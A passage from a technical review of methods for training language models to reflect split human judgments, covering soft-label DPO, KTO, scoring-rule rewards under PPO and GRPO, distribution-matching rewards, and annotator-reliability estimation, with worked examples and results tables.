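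Results on another of their datasets, annotated by AI models, show the effect of each change. Majority labels gave an accuracy of 78.5%. Using the new method only to choose a winner raised it to 85.5%, and adding the soft loss raised it to 90.0%. The AUROC rose from 0.541 to 0.600 and then to 0.649, so the soft loss contributed a little under half of that gain.

These AUROCs are much higher than those Zhang and colleagues found for reward models, which were below 0.5 on MultiPref. The tests are not comparable, because Pan and colleagues compared pairs with high agreement to pairs with high disagreement. Pan and colleagues' model also already had an AUROC of 0.726 before any preference training.

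Pan and colleagues also scored how well the model expressed uncertainty on contested pairs. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the predicted share and 0.5, so predictions nearer 50% score higher regardless of the actual vote. A model that correctly predicts 70% on a 70/30 pair scores 0.80, while one that predicts 50% for every pair gets the maximum of 1. The soft-label model scored 0.921 on MultiPref, against 0.900 for DPO and 0.920 before training, but because of this flaw the result is no evidence that it learned the vote shares.

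The most useful result for sampled answers is that soft labels seem to have prevented the loss of variety that ordinary DPO caused. On prompts where annotators disagreed, the entropy of the model's responses was 6.66 before training, 5.75 after ordinary DPO and 6.87 after training with soft labels. Entropy cannot show whether the additional variety reflected the annotators' different preferences or only different wording.

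### Unpaired labels and KTO

*KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which trains on single responses with a binary label, desirable or undesirable, rather than on preference pairs. The method draws on prospect theory, an account of how people weigh gains and losses differently.

Suppose ten annotators see only response A, and seven call it desirable. Let u be β times the amount by which log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] exceeds a reference point. In the version of the loss given in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025), each desirable label adds a value proportional to σ(u) and each undesirable one a value proportional to σ(−u), and training maximises the total. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, the average value is

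0.7σ(u) + 0.3σ(−u) = 0.3 + 0.4σ(u)

which always increases with u. The three undesirable labels slow the rise in A's probability and never stop it. DPO's loss has a balancing point because it takes the logarithm of σ, so confident errors become very costly. Without the logarithm, KTO follows the weighted majority. Giving undesirable labels more than 7/3 times the weight of desirable ones would reverse the direction, and training would then keep reducing A's probability.

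### Predicting a belief before the response

Group Distributional Preference Optimization keeps the split out of the preference loss altogether. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, train the model to write a belief first, such as a level of agreement with a statement, and then a response that expresses it. (Papers abbreviate both this method and the geometric version of DPO as GDPO, but the two are unrelated.) The probability of a response is

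p(y | x) = Σ p(b | x) p(y | b, x)

where the sum runs over the possible beliefs b. Training combines two losses. The first brings the probabilities of the belief tokens close to the group's shares. The second is a DPO loss that compares two responses given a particular belief.

On the running item, the first loss teaches the model to write belief A 70% of the time and belief B 30% of the time. The second teaches it to prefer response A after belief A and response B after belief B. No contradictory records remain, so h can grow without limit within each belief without doing harm. The model learns the 70% through supervised training on the belief token, and that part of the loss contains neither β nor a reference model. A soft label attaches the 70% to the pair of responses instead, so β and the reference model distort it in the model's answers.

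Yao and colleagues tested this on a survey of opinions on global issues. They used GPT-3.5 to turn survey questions and answers into short dialogues, and the preferred responses followed the distribution of answers in each of three countries. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon distance (based on the divergence used earlier) between Pythia-2.8B's belief probabilities and the survey's.

| Training | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
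|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| Group Distributional Preference Optimization | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |

The order was the same for GPT-2 Large in every country, and also in a second task in which the models wrote a film rating followed by a review. DPO training roughly tripled Pythia's distance from the survey, even though the preferred responses were in the right proportions.

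Yao and colleagues attribute this to conflicting records cancelling each other out, but the records cancel only at βh = ln(7/3), where the model has learned the vote correctly. Based on the algebra, a more likely cause is that the reference model had already learned the shares through supervised fine-tuning, so DPO counted the votes a second time. Any β below 1 would have exaggerated the shares further. Negative reward margins on minority records, which Yao and colleagues also present as a failure, occur even when a model has learned the split perfectly. On a 7–3 vote, such a model has a margin of −0.85 on every record for B.

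The first loss produced most of the improvement, and the second alone did not calibrate the beliefs. The result is therefore mainly evidence for supervised training on shares, with DPO used to train the written responses. The distances cover only the belief tokens. GPT-4o judged that the response expressed the stated belief in 47% to 63% of cases across the two models and three countries, so the proportions of opinions in the responses could differ considerably from those in the belief tokens.

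The method needs data in which the beliefs are explicit, which most preference datasets lack. Yao and colleagues suggest inferring the beliefs with software that detects a text's stance. Their method also needs a separate model for each group, and *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) criticises this family of methods for generally depending on known groups. EM-DPO avoids that requirement by inferring hidden types from the votes, but it is much less certain to find the right types. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists both methods among the variants designed for annotators who differ, along with one that minimises the loss for the worst-off group.

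Even after training, the answers depend on how the developer generates them. *A-IPO* (2025) notes that one can either sample a belief or always use the most probable one. In the running example, always using the most probable belief would remove B from the answers, even if training were perfect.

### Five ways to handle disagreement about toxicity

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a large comparison of DPO with and without human disagreement. The study measured the toxicity and emotional awareness of the trained models' responses, but not whether the responses matched the distribution of human judgments.

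They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses from an uncensored chatbot to prompts about gender, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt–response pairs, with an average of 3.1 raters each. Raters gave different scores in 85.3% of cases. Some differences followed demographic lines. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White ones of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. (The paper describes these as differences in the ratings themselves, but they come from odds ratios.)

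DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, but these participants rated responses one at a time. Ali and colleagues therefore built pairs from the ratings, accepting the response rated better on the chosen dimension and rejecting the other. Since each person rated only five items drawn at random from 1,761, most pairs probably combine ratings from different people. The repeated records would then reflect differences between raters' standards as well as between the responses.

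The researchers compared five ways of handling disagreement between raters. Suppose three people rate a response's toxicity as 1, 2 and 4. The first method keeps all three ratings. The second uses their average, rounded to the nearest point, which is 2. The third uses the most common rating and breaks ties at random, so here it could choose any of the three. The fourth uses one rater's score, and the fifth keeps only items on which everyone agreed, so it would exclude this response. The researchers trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on each version of the data, and GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 1.

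| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal, but there are other explanations for the result. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many ratings as methods that leave one per item, and requiring full agreement discards about 85% of the items. Majority voting among three people on a five-point scale often ends in a tie, which may be why it did little better than picking a rater at random. Averaging also leaves one rating per item, yet it did almost as well as keeping them all. This suggests that using everyone's rating helps reduce toxicity, but that preserving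 the disagreement adds little further reduction.

A model can also become less toxic without representing the raters better. If three in ten people find a blunt response acceptable, a model that matched the raters would sometimes give it, and would score as more toxic than one that never did. The experiment also could not detect a split in the models' answers, because they answered at temperature 0.

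The choice of raters had smaller effects. Models trained on women's ratings were 0.035 less toxic than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.

Finer rating scales reduced toxicity somewhat more. The reduction was 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a binary one. The researchers derived the three-point and binary ratings from the five-point ratings. The binary version also left out neutral ratings, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

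Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with GRPO, training on toxicity and emotional awareness together and keeping all the ratings. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. For GRPO, they converted each toxicity rating into a reward, from 1.0 for "strongly disagree" that a response is toxic to 0.0 for "strongly agree", with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 for the ratings in between. But GRPO scores newly sampled responses, and they do not explain how a person's rating applies to a response that nobody has rated. The result is therefore weak evidence about the two algorithms in general. They did not test PPO.

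## Reinforcement learning with rewards that score a distribution

PPO needs a single numerical reward for each response, which can measure how well a distribution matches human votes rather than how much people like the response. With such a reward, reinforcement learning can teach a model to state a split ("about 70% would say A") or to produce one by answering A in 70% of samples.

### Scoring a stated share against one vote

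Suppose the model answers the running item with a number s, its estimate of the share of people who choose A. The training code compares s with one annotator's vote. Under the log score, the reward is log s if that annotator chose A and log(1 − s) if they chose B. The average over annotators is

0.7 log s + 0.3 log(1 − s)

This is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed and s in place of the model's probability of A. It therefore peaks at s = 0.7, where its derivative, 0.7/s − 0.3/(1 − s), is zero.

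A score for probability forecasts is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is highest when the forecast equals the true probability. The log score is proper, and so is the Brier score, −(v − s)², where v is 1 for a vote for A and 0 for a vote for B. On the running item, the Brier score averages −0.21 − (s − 0.7)², which also peaks at s = 0.7. The absolute error, −|v − s|, is not proper. Its average is 0.4s − 0.7, so the model would score highest by stating 100%.

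| Stated share for A | Log score on a vote for A | Log score on a vote for B | Average log score | Average Brier score | Average absolute error (negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.250 | −0.500 |
| 70% | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 | −0.210 | −0.420 |
| 90% | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 | −0.250 | −0.340 |
| 99% | −0.010 | −4.605 | −1.389 | −0.294 | −0.304 |

PPO tends to settle on one best response. This removes the minority's verdict when each response is a single verdict, but it does no harm here, because the best response is "70%" and the developer wants the model to give it every time.

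Unlike supervised fine-tuning on written percentages, a scoring rule also works with one vote per item, if the model is trained on many similar items, and penalises larger errors more. On the running item, "60%" has an average log score of −0.63 and "10%" has −1.64. A model that outputs 60% for half its users and 80% for the rest averages −0.636, which is worse than outputting 70% for everyone.

The KL penalty should be weak when the model states a share. If the true share is 70%, answering "70%" beats answering "60%" by only 0.022 in average log score. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of answering "70%" rather than "60%" are therefore just 1.24 times the reference model's. With β = 0.001, they are over two billion times the reference model's. A small β therefore makes a stated share more accurate, although it ruins the split when the model is trained to give verdicts and the share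 is measured by sampling them.

### Calibration after PPO and GRPO

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models with the log score on single yes-or-no outcomes. Their synthetic dataset has 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own probability of "yes". The test on this dataset used a table of probabilities over 99 possible answers, from 0.01 to 0.99, in place of a language model.

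Their other dataset comes from an experiment that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down individual genes in cells. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, generated written reasoning and then a probability from 1% to 99% that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test genes were absent from the training data.

The table shows expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency after grouping predictions with similar probabilities. It also shows AUROC, here the chance that a "yes" case gets a higher probability than a "no" case. RLOO is a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

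| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Calibration error, CRISPR | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic data, GRPO learned to state the highest available probability for every category above 50% and the lowest for every category below it. Accuracy at a 50% threshold was nearly the same for all four algorithms, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration. PPO's clipping did not affect calibration, even with very tight limits.

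The CRISPR result for GRPO does not show the best it can do, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the same late stage of training as the other algorithms, even though its reward on validation data had begun to fall early.

These outcomes are random draws (the synthetic answers) and measurements of cells (the CRISPR answers), not human judgments. The algebra is the same for votes, but a model must also infer from an item's text how people would split, and the reward models tested on contested pairs did this poorly. Low calibration error alone would not show that a model had learned this skill. For example, half of the CRISPR answers are "yes", so a model that always predicted 50% would be almost perfectly calibrated.

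### Why dividing by the standard deviation causes overconfidence

GRPO scores every response in a group against the same vote. Suppose half the responses in a group state 70% for the running item and half state 80%. The next table shows the advantage of the "80%" responses.

| Calculation | On a vote for A | On a vote for B | Average over the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the group's mean reward | +0.067 | −0.203 | −0.014 |
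| Also divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

With subtraction alone, "80%" loses three times as much on a vote for B as it gains on a vote for A. This outweighs the larger number of votes for A, so training moves the model towards 70%. Division makes the gain and the loss equal, so the seven votes for A outweigh the three for B and the model moves to 80% and beyond. The Brier score has the same problem, because subtraction and division together turn any two different rewards in equal numbers into +1 and −1.

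The bias grows as the model becomes more confident. Bereket and Leskovec show that once most of the stated probabilities are above 50%, rewards vary more on "no" outcomes than on "yes" outcomes, so dividing by the spread of the rewards shrinks the penalty for overconfidence.

Removing the division fixes this. If an item has many votes, a developer could instead score every response against the recorded shares. "70%" would then get −0.611 and "80%" would get −0.639, regardless of which annotator came next, and "70%" would stay ahead after the division. Bereket and Leskovec mention training on estimated probabilities but warn that reliable estimates may not exist beforehand.

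### Stated distributions in opinion surveys

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) also used PPO to train models to state the distribution of human opinions. Three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters wrote out a probability for each answer option on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries, and OpinionQA, which covers demographic groups in the United States. Each group's reward measured how close these probabilities were to that group's distribution. A weighted combination of these rewards formed the single reward for PPO, with more weight on groups that had scored poorly so far.

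Scores on GlobalOpinionQA are based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.861 for Gemma-2-2B, 0.848 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.824 for Qwen3-0.6B. For each model, the lowest-scoring country was within 0.02 of the average. Supervised fine-tuning scored roughly 0.73 to 0.79. On OpinionQA, where the score is based on Wasserstein distance, the two larger models reached 0.872. Before training, the three models had scored between 0.681 and 0.763.

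This is evidence that PPO can teach stated distributions of opinion, but not that it does so better than supervised fine-tuning. Srewa and colleagues trained the fine-tuned baseline only on the most frequent answer to each question, not on the share each answer received. They also took the target distributions from a separate model that predicts each group's answers from a few examples. They used its predictions for both training and testing, so errors in that model would not lower the scores.

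Training also scored each response against every group's distribution at once. If one country splits 90/10 and another 50/50, no single stated distribution is right for both, and the choice of distance affects which compromise scores best. With two options, the Wasserstein distance is the absolute error in the stated share, so the average Wasserstein reward is highest at the median group's share. For three groups with shares of 90%, 50% and 50%, the highest-scoring answer is 50%, although the average share is 63%.

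### Rewarding answers that are too rare in a group

To train a sampled distribution, the reward must depend on how often the model gives each answer. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, describe a method from Meta that does this with GRPO:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A classifier assigns each response to a category, such as A or B.
3. The training code counts the share of each category and compares it with a target.
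4. Responses in categories that are too rare get a higher reward than responses in categories that are too common.

The size of the reward comes from a divergence D between the target q and the model's shares p. Changing the model's weights changes D through each share, so the gradient of D is the sum over categories of ∂D/∂p(y) times the gradient of p(y). The gradient of p(y) is the average, over sampled responses, of the gradient of a response's log-probability, counting only the responses in category y. Substituting this gives an ordinary policy gradient in which a response in category y has the reward

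r(y) = −∂D/∂p(y)

Adding the same constant to every category's reward has no effect on the average gradient, because the shares always sum to 1.

For half the squared distance, ½ Σ [p(y) − q(y)]², the reward is q(y) − p(y). For the forward KL divergence, Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)], the reward is q(y)/p(y), and subtracting 1 makes this reward zero when the shares match. In practice, the observed share in the group is used as an estimate of p(y). Suppose a group of ten responses has nine A's and one B, and the target is 70/30.

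| Divergence | Reward | Each A | The single B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | q − p | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Forward KL | q/p − 1 | −0.22 | +2.00 |
| Reverse KL | log(q/p) | −0.25 | +1.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log(m/p), where m is the midpoint of q and p | −0.06 | +0.35 |

All four rewards favour B until it reaches its target share. Forward KL gives rare answers the strongest correction. Forward KL's rewards match those from inverse probability scaling with vote shares, apart from the constant, so on average it also moves the model in the same way as supervised fine-tuning on the soft label.

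Standard GRPO removes these differences when there are only two answers. After it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, every row of the table becomes −0.33 for each A and +3 for the B. The choice of divergence matters only with three or more categories, or when the developer adds another reward.

Sampling noise causes a small error. On the running item, standard GRPO settles at about 72% A instead of 70%, averaged over random groups of ten and ignoring the KL penalty and clipping. Larger groups reduce the error.

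In principle, the target could also be a single random vote instead of the 70/30 split. The squared-distance and forward-KL rewards are linear in q, so this substitution leaves their averages unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation would break this too, because every vote would produce an equally large update and the model would learn the majority answer. Reverse KL can't use single votes because it would require the logarithm of zero.

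### Experiments with chosen mixtures

Kulkarni and colleagues chose all the targets themselves rather than deriving them from human votes. One target assigned 20% of the answers to each of five categories. The other, which they call peaked, excluded two of those categories and split the answers equally among the other three.

In the simplest test, Qwen3-4B named one of five items from a list, such as the oceans. On topics outside the training data, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the equal target ranged from 0.047 with the forward-KL reward to 0.090 with squared distance. Sampling noise alone gives about 0.017. The peaked target, which excluded the first two items in alphabetical order, was much harder to match on new topics. Even with forward KL, the divergence rose from 0.020 on training topics to 0.147 on new ones. When the prompt didn't list the options, 10% to 24% of answers on new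 topics were outside the valid set.

In more realistic tests, the model had to solve mathematics problems in a mixture of five human languages and programming problems in a mixture of five programming languages. The prompts did not name a language. The training reward combined the distribution reward with a reward for correct answers. The next table compares the model's accuracy with that of a model trained on correctness alone, and shows the divergence from the peaked target for two of the rewards.

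| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, both rewards | Divergence, reverse KL | Divergence, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.006 | 0.095 |

The model matched the targets closely, but accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower than with the correctness reward alone. Both targets required the programming model to use Go, which probably explains some of the drop. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 15.1% of the problems it attempted in Go and 46.5% of those in C++. This comparison is rough because the model chose which language to use for each problem. Contested questions have no correct answer, but a developer who also rewards clarity or harmlessness could face a similar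 trade-off if the minority's answers score lower on those qualities.

When trained on correctness alone, the model drifted from a nearly even mixture of languages toward a single language, which was not always the expected one. It wrote mostly in Chinese on GSM8K and mostly in Spanish on MATH.

An answer can also disappear and not come back because, as with inverse probability scaling, B cannot be rewarded in a group that contains no B's. In some runs, a category included in the target fell below 2% of responses. At 2%, a group of sixteen responses has a 72% chance of containing no example of the category. The original Qwen model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so Kulkarni and colleagues first had to fine-tune it on solutions in all five languages, though this did not always keep a category from disappearing.

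For human judgments, the main gap in the evidence is that each test used the same target distribution for every prompt. The method allows a different target for each prompt, but the model would have to infer from the text whether people split 70/30, 55/45 or 95/5 on a contested item. The poor results on new topics with the peaked target suggest that this may be hard to learn.

### GAPO and alignment games

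The squared-distance reward generalises GAPO, an earlier method from Amazon described in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues, 2025). With L valid answers, a valid response gets 1 − (p − 1/L), where p is its answer's share of the valid responses in the group, and an invalid response gets −1. In a group of nine A's and one B, each A gets 0.6 and the B gets 1.4. The rewards become equal when the group splits 50/50, so GAPO would overstate the minority on the running item.

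When a user asks for a random choice, each option should be equally likely. When two Qwen2.5 models chose from unfamiliar lists of eight items after training, their divergence from even shares was below 0.1, compared with above 0.3 for models without this training. Asked 500 times for one example from a broad category, such as a city, the larger model gave 147 different answers on average, up from 24. The effect on general ability was mixed. The larger model's GSM8K score fell from 83.5% to 77.2% under strict answer matching but rose from 86.5% to 90.5% under flexible matching, so the training may have affected its answer format more than its mathematical ability.

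Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, give a more general theory that treats training as a game between the policy and a target distribution over final answers. The developer's goal, such as variety or agreement, determines how the target depends on the policy. For a fixed target q, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) q(y), where q(y) is the target share of the final answer in response y.

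A biased reference model therefore distorts the split, as it does with PPO at β = 1. A variant that Mohri and colleagues call "targeted exploration" corrects this by using log q(y) − log p(y) as the reward, which is the reverse-KL reward in MaD-RL. Because this reward falls as an answer becomes more common, the KL penalty has much less influence. For example, if the target is 70% A and the reference model answers A 90% of the time, the optimum is about 71% A at β = 0.04, the value used in the MaD-RL experiments.

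They did not test this variant on split human judgments. They rewarded a model for agreeing with the most common answer across versions of a question, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by 3 to 9 percentage points. Rewarding the most common answer is useful for mathematics, but on a contested item it would remove the minority's answer.

Rewards that use the logarithm of an answer's share also have an error when the share is estimated from a small group of responses. Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) analyze this error in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*. With K responses and a true share of p, the estimated logarithm is too low on average by about (1 − p)/(2Kp). With K = 16, this is 0.01 for an answer with a 70% share and 0.07 for one with a 30% share, so the error is larger for rarer answers. They prove that rewards that are polynomials in the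 share, such as squared distance, can be estimated without this error. For logarithms, they derive a table of corrected values that reduces the error and adds no work during training. These results are theoretical, and in MaD-RL's tests the logarithmic reverse-KL reward still matched the peaked targets better than squared distance did.

### Comparison with supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage when the model should reason before it answers. Supervised fine-tuning on option letters, as in the work of Suh and colleagues, reads the probability of option A directly from the model. If the model reasons first, that probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to A, which has too many terms to compute. Both kinds of distribution reward need only the final answer, so the model can learn to reason without examples of good reasoning.

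It is unclear whether the reasoning improves the shares, because Bereket and Leskovec did not compare their models with ones that answered immediately. They also caution that calibrated predictions do not necessarily reflect careful reasoning about uncertainty.

Indirect evidence comes from models that were not trained on distribution rewards. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to predict how annotators had split on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot responses. They compared reasoning models, trained on problems with one correct answer, with chat models built on the same base. On items where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models were closer to the human shares in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the chat models to reason step by step improved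 their predictions in 70% of comparisons on the same items. Reasoning can apparently help models predict disagreement, but training it on problems with one correct answer seems to make it less effective for this task.

Ni and colleagues also found that stated shares were closer than sampled ones in 98% of comparisons on these items. But the test favoured stated shares, because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label.

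A reward for sampled answers needs a classifier during training, and the classifier's mistakes become part of the target. If it labels one in ten B answers as A, a model that appears to match a 70/30 split between A and B actually answers B 33% of the time. The model may also learn wordings that the classifier mislabels. A reward for stated shares needs only code that reads a number. Supervised fine-tuning needs no classifier during training, though someone still has to group free-text answers to check the result.

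*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) shows how large that difference can be. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on OpinionQA with cross-entropy, without sampling any responses, reduced its average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. For short open answers from the game show *Family Feud*, Jo sampled 100 words per question and grouped them by meaning. The fine-tuned model's answers were still a total variation distance of 0.67 from the survey answers, and on 20% of the test questions none of them matched a survey answer.

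Sampling also takes a lot of compute. For a one-letter answer, supervised fine-tuning computes the exact gradient from the model's probabilities in a single pass. Ten sampled responses give only as precise an estimate of the model's share of A as ten votes give of the public's, and a group of 32 still has a standard error of 0.08. In the CRISPR experiment, the model wrote four responses of up to 2,048 tokens each to learn from one yes-or-no outcome. If the answer is a single letter and needs no reasoning, supervised fine-tuning has the same target and takes much less compute.

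## Label errors, data costs and the order of training stages

The loss function determines how a method uses a given set of votes. A developer must still decide which votes to trust, what data to pay for and which method to run last, and each of these decisions can change the split in the finished model.

### Careless votes

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model labelling errors along with real opinions. If everyone would choose A on some item but one vote in ten is a misclick, the recorded votes split 90/10. The loss is lowest when the model matches that split, so the trained model gives an answer that nobody holds in a tenth of its samples. On the running item, where 70% would choose A, the same error rate lowers A's recorded share to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Such errors move every split towards 50/50, and they have the largest effect on items where people agree most.

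Collecting more votes does not help, because a tenth of the new votes are wrong too. A developer who knows the error rate e can recover the true share as (observed share − e)/(1 − 2e), which turns 0.66 back into 0.7. The formula works only if errors are equally likely in both directions.

Reward models and DPO learn the same errors when they train on every vote. PPO with a small β removes most of these errors from the model's answers, but it removes carefully considered minority opinions in the same way.

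### Estimating annotators' reliability

In most datasets the error rate is unknown and differs between annotators. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate it during preference training. They assume that each vote is a possibly corrupted record of a "noise-free" preference, and give each annotator a reliability η, the chance that a vote of theirs matches it. Training uses expectation-maximisation, like EM-DPO, and repeats two steps:

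1. For each vote, compute the probability w that it is correct. If the model currently gives the recorded preference a probability of p, then w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
2. Train the policy on the vote with weight w and on the opposite vote with weight 1 − w. Then set each annotator's η to the average w of their votes.

If η = 0.9 and the model puts the preference for A at 0.7, w is 0.95 for a vote for A and 0.79 for a vote for B. When w is below 0.5, a vote counts mainly in favour of the response the annotator rejected.

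Cao and colleagues tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each model's responses with reference responses. The table shows win rates adjusted for length.

| Training data | Starting model | DPO | DPO with RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| UltraFeedback prompts | Llama-3-8B | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| MultiPref | Mistral-7B | 28.8% | 31.8% |
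| MultiPref | Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 41.1% |

The UltraFeedback data do not identify annotators, so the method estimated a single reliability for all the labels. The seven-point gain depended on the starting reliability. With values other than 0.9, the win rate was about 31%, still above ordinary DPO. In a separate test with artificial errors, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones.

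Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate annotators' reliability before training the policy. For each annotator, they estimate the probabilities that the person votes for A, for B or for a tie, given each possible true preference. This distinguishes annotators who avoid taking sides from those who vote at random. They then infer the most probable true preference for each pair, drop the pairs inferred to be ties, and train with DPO on the rest. They report that adding this procedure to standard methods improved results on alignment benchmarks.

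Their method also gives contested pairs less weight. If H is the entropy in bits of the reliability-weighted votes, the agreement score is s = 1 − H and the weight is

½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1]

where λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With λ = 1 and equally reliable annotators, the running item has a weight of 0.56 and a unanimous item 0.88. Even a perfect tie between equally reliable annotators would have a weight of 0.5. The target for a contested pair is still a single winner, so training pushes the model towards that answer without limit, only more slowly.

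### When a consistent minority looks unreliable

Both methods estimate an annotator's reliability from how well their votes fit a shared preference. This works for misclicks, but it also gives low ratings to annotators who consistently apply a minority view.

Suppose RE-PO applies its two steps to a dataset of many items like the running one, and the same three annotators dissent on all of them. Every annotator starts with a reliability of 0.9. The model starts at 70% for A and fits the weighted votes exactly in each round.

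| Round | Reliability of the seven | Reliability of the three | Model's probability that A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.90 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 81% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 92% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 99% |

By the third round, the procedure counts the dissenters' votes mostly as votes for A. It is working as designed, because assuming that one group is always right and the other always wrong lets the model predict every vote perfectly, and no other explanation can fit the data better.

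The same procedure settles at a quite different result, about 74% for A, if all ten annotators waver and each chooses A 70% of the time. People with firm minority views therefore lose more influence than people who cannot decide.

Real annotators rarely dissent on everything, so the effect should be weaker in practice. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true reliabilities, but the proof assumes that the model's preferences already match the true preferences, which the votes are supposed to reveal on a contested item. RE-PO rated most of MultiPref's 227 annotators as reliable and discounted the votes of a sizeable minority. A low score does not distinguish annotators who were careless from those who had different values.

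A safer check is self-consistency, which Ghafouri and colleagues used to filter annotators. Dissenters give the same answer when an item is repeated, but people who click at random often do not. Items with an obvious answer can also expose inattention. Neither check requires a right answer for the contested items.

### What each method costs

Votes, written answers and computing time all cost money, and the methods need them in different amounts.

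| Method | What people supply | Other models needed in training | New responses sampled in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on individual answers | One chosen or written answer per record | None | No |
| SFT on shares | Several votes per item, or published survey results | None | No |
| DPO on a split vote | Votes on a pair of responses, several per pair for a soft label | Reference model | No |
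| PPO with a reward model | Votes on pairs, plus prompts without labels | Reference, reward and value models | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a distribution reward | Votes or target shares for each prompt | Reference model, and a classifier for sampled free-text answers | Yes |

PPO's value model estimates the average reward used as the baseline. DPO's reference model doesn't have to take up extra memory. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) trained a small set of added weights on top of a frozen 70-billion-parameter model and switched them off whenever DPO needed the reference probabilities. Sampling is harder to avoid. Each of Ziaei's reinforcement learning runs had to generate about 400,000 answers, eight for each of 50,000 survey records.

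Test items need more votes than training items. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends accounting for the sampling error in human shares in any comparison with a model. Estimating a 70% share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 votes per item. Training items can have fewer votes each because a model combines information from similar items.

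Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, studied how to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT and DPO, using budgets of up to 20,000 examples and more than 1,000 training runs. With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With larger budgets, a mixture worked best, and the best share of preference data grew with the budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

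Skipping SFT entirely worked poorly, especially in mathematics. The starting model often gave only a final answer, and DPO alone did not teach it the step-by-step format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO raised the score on school mathematics problems by 15 to 20%. In this study, preference labels were cheaper than SFT examples, at $0.0011 versus $0.0023 each when GPT-4o produced the annotations.

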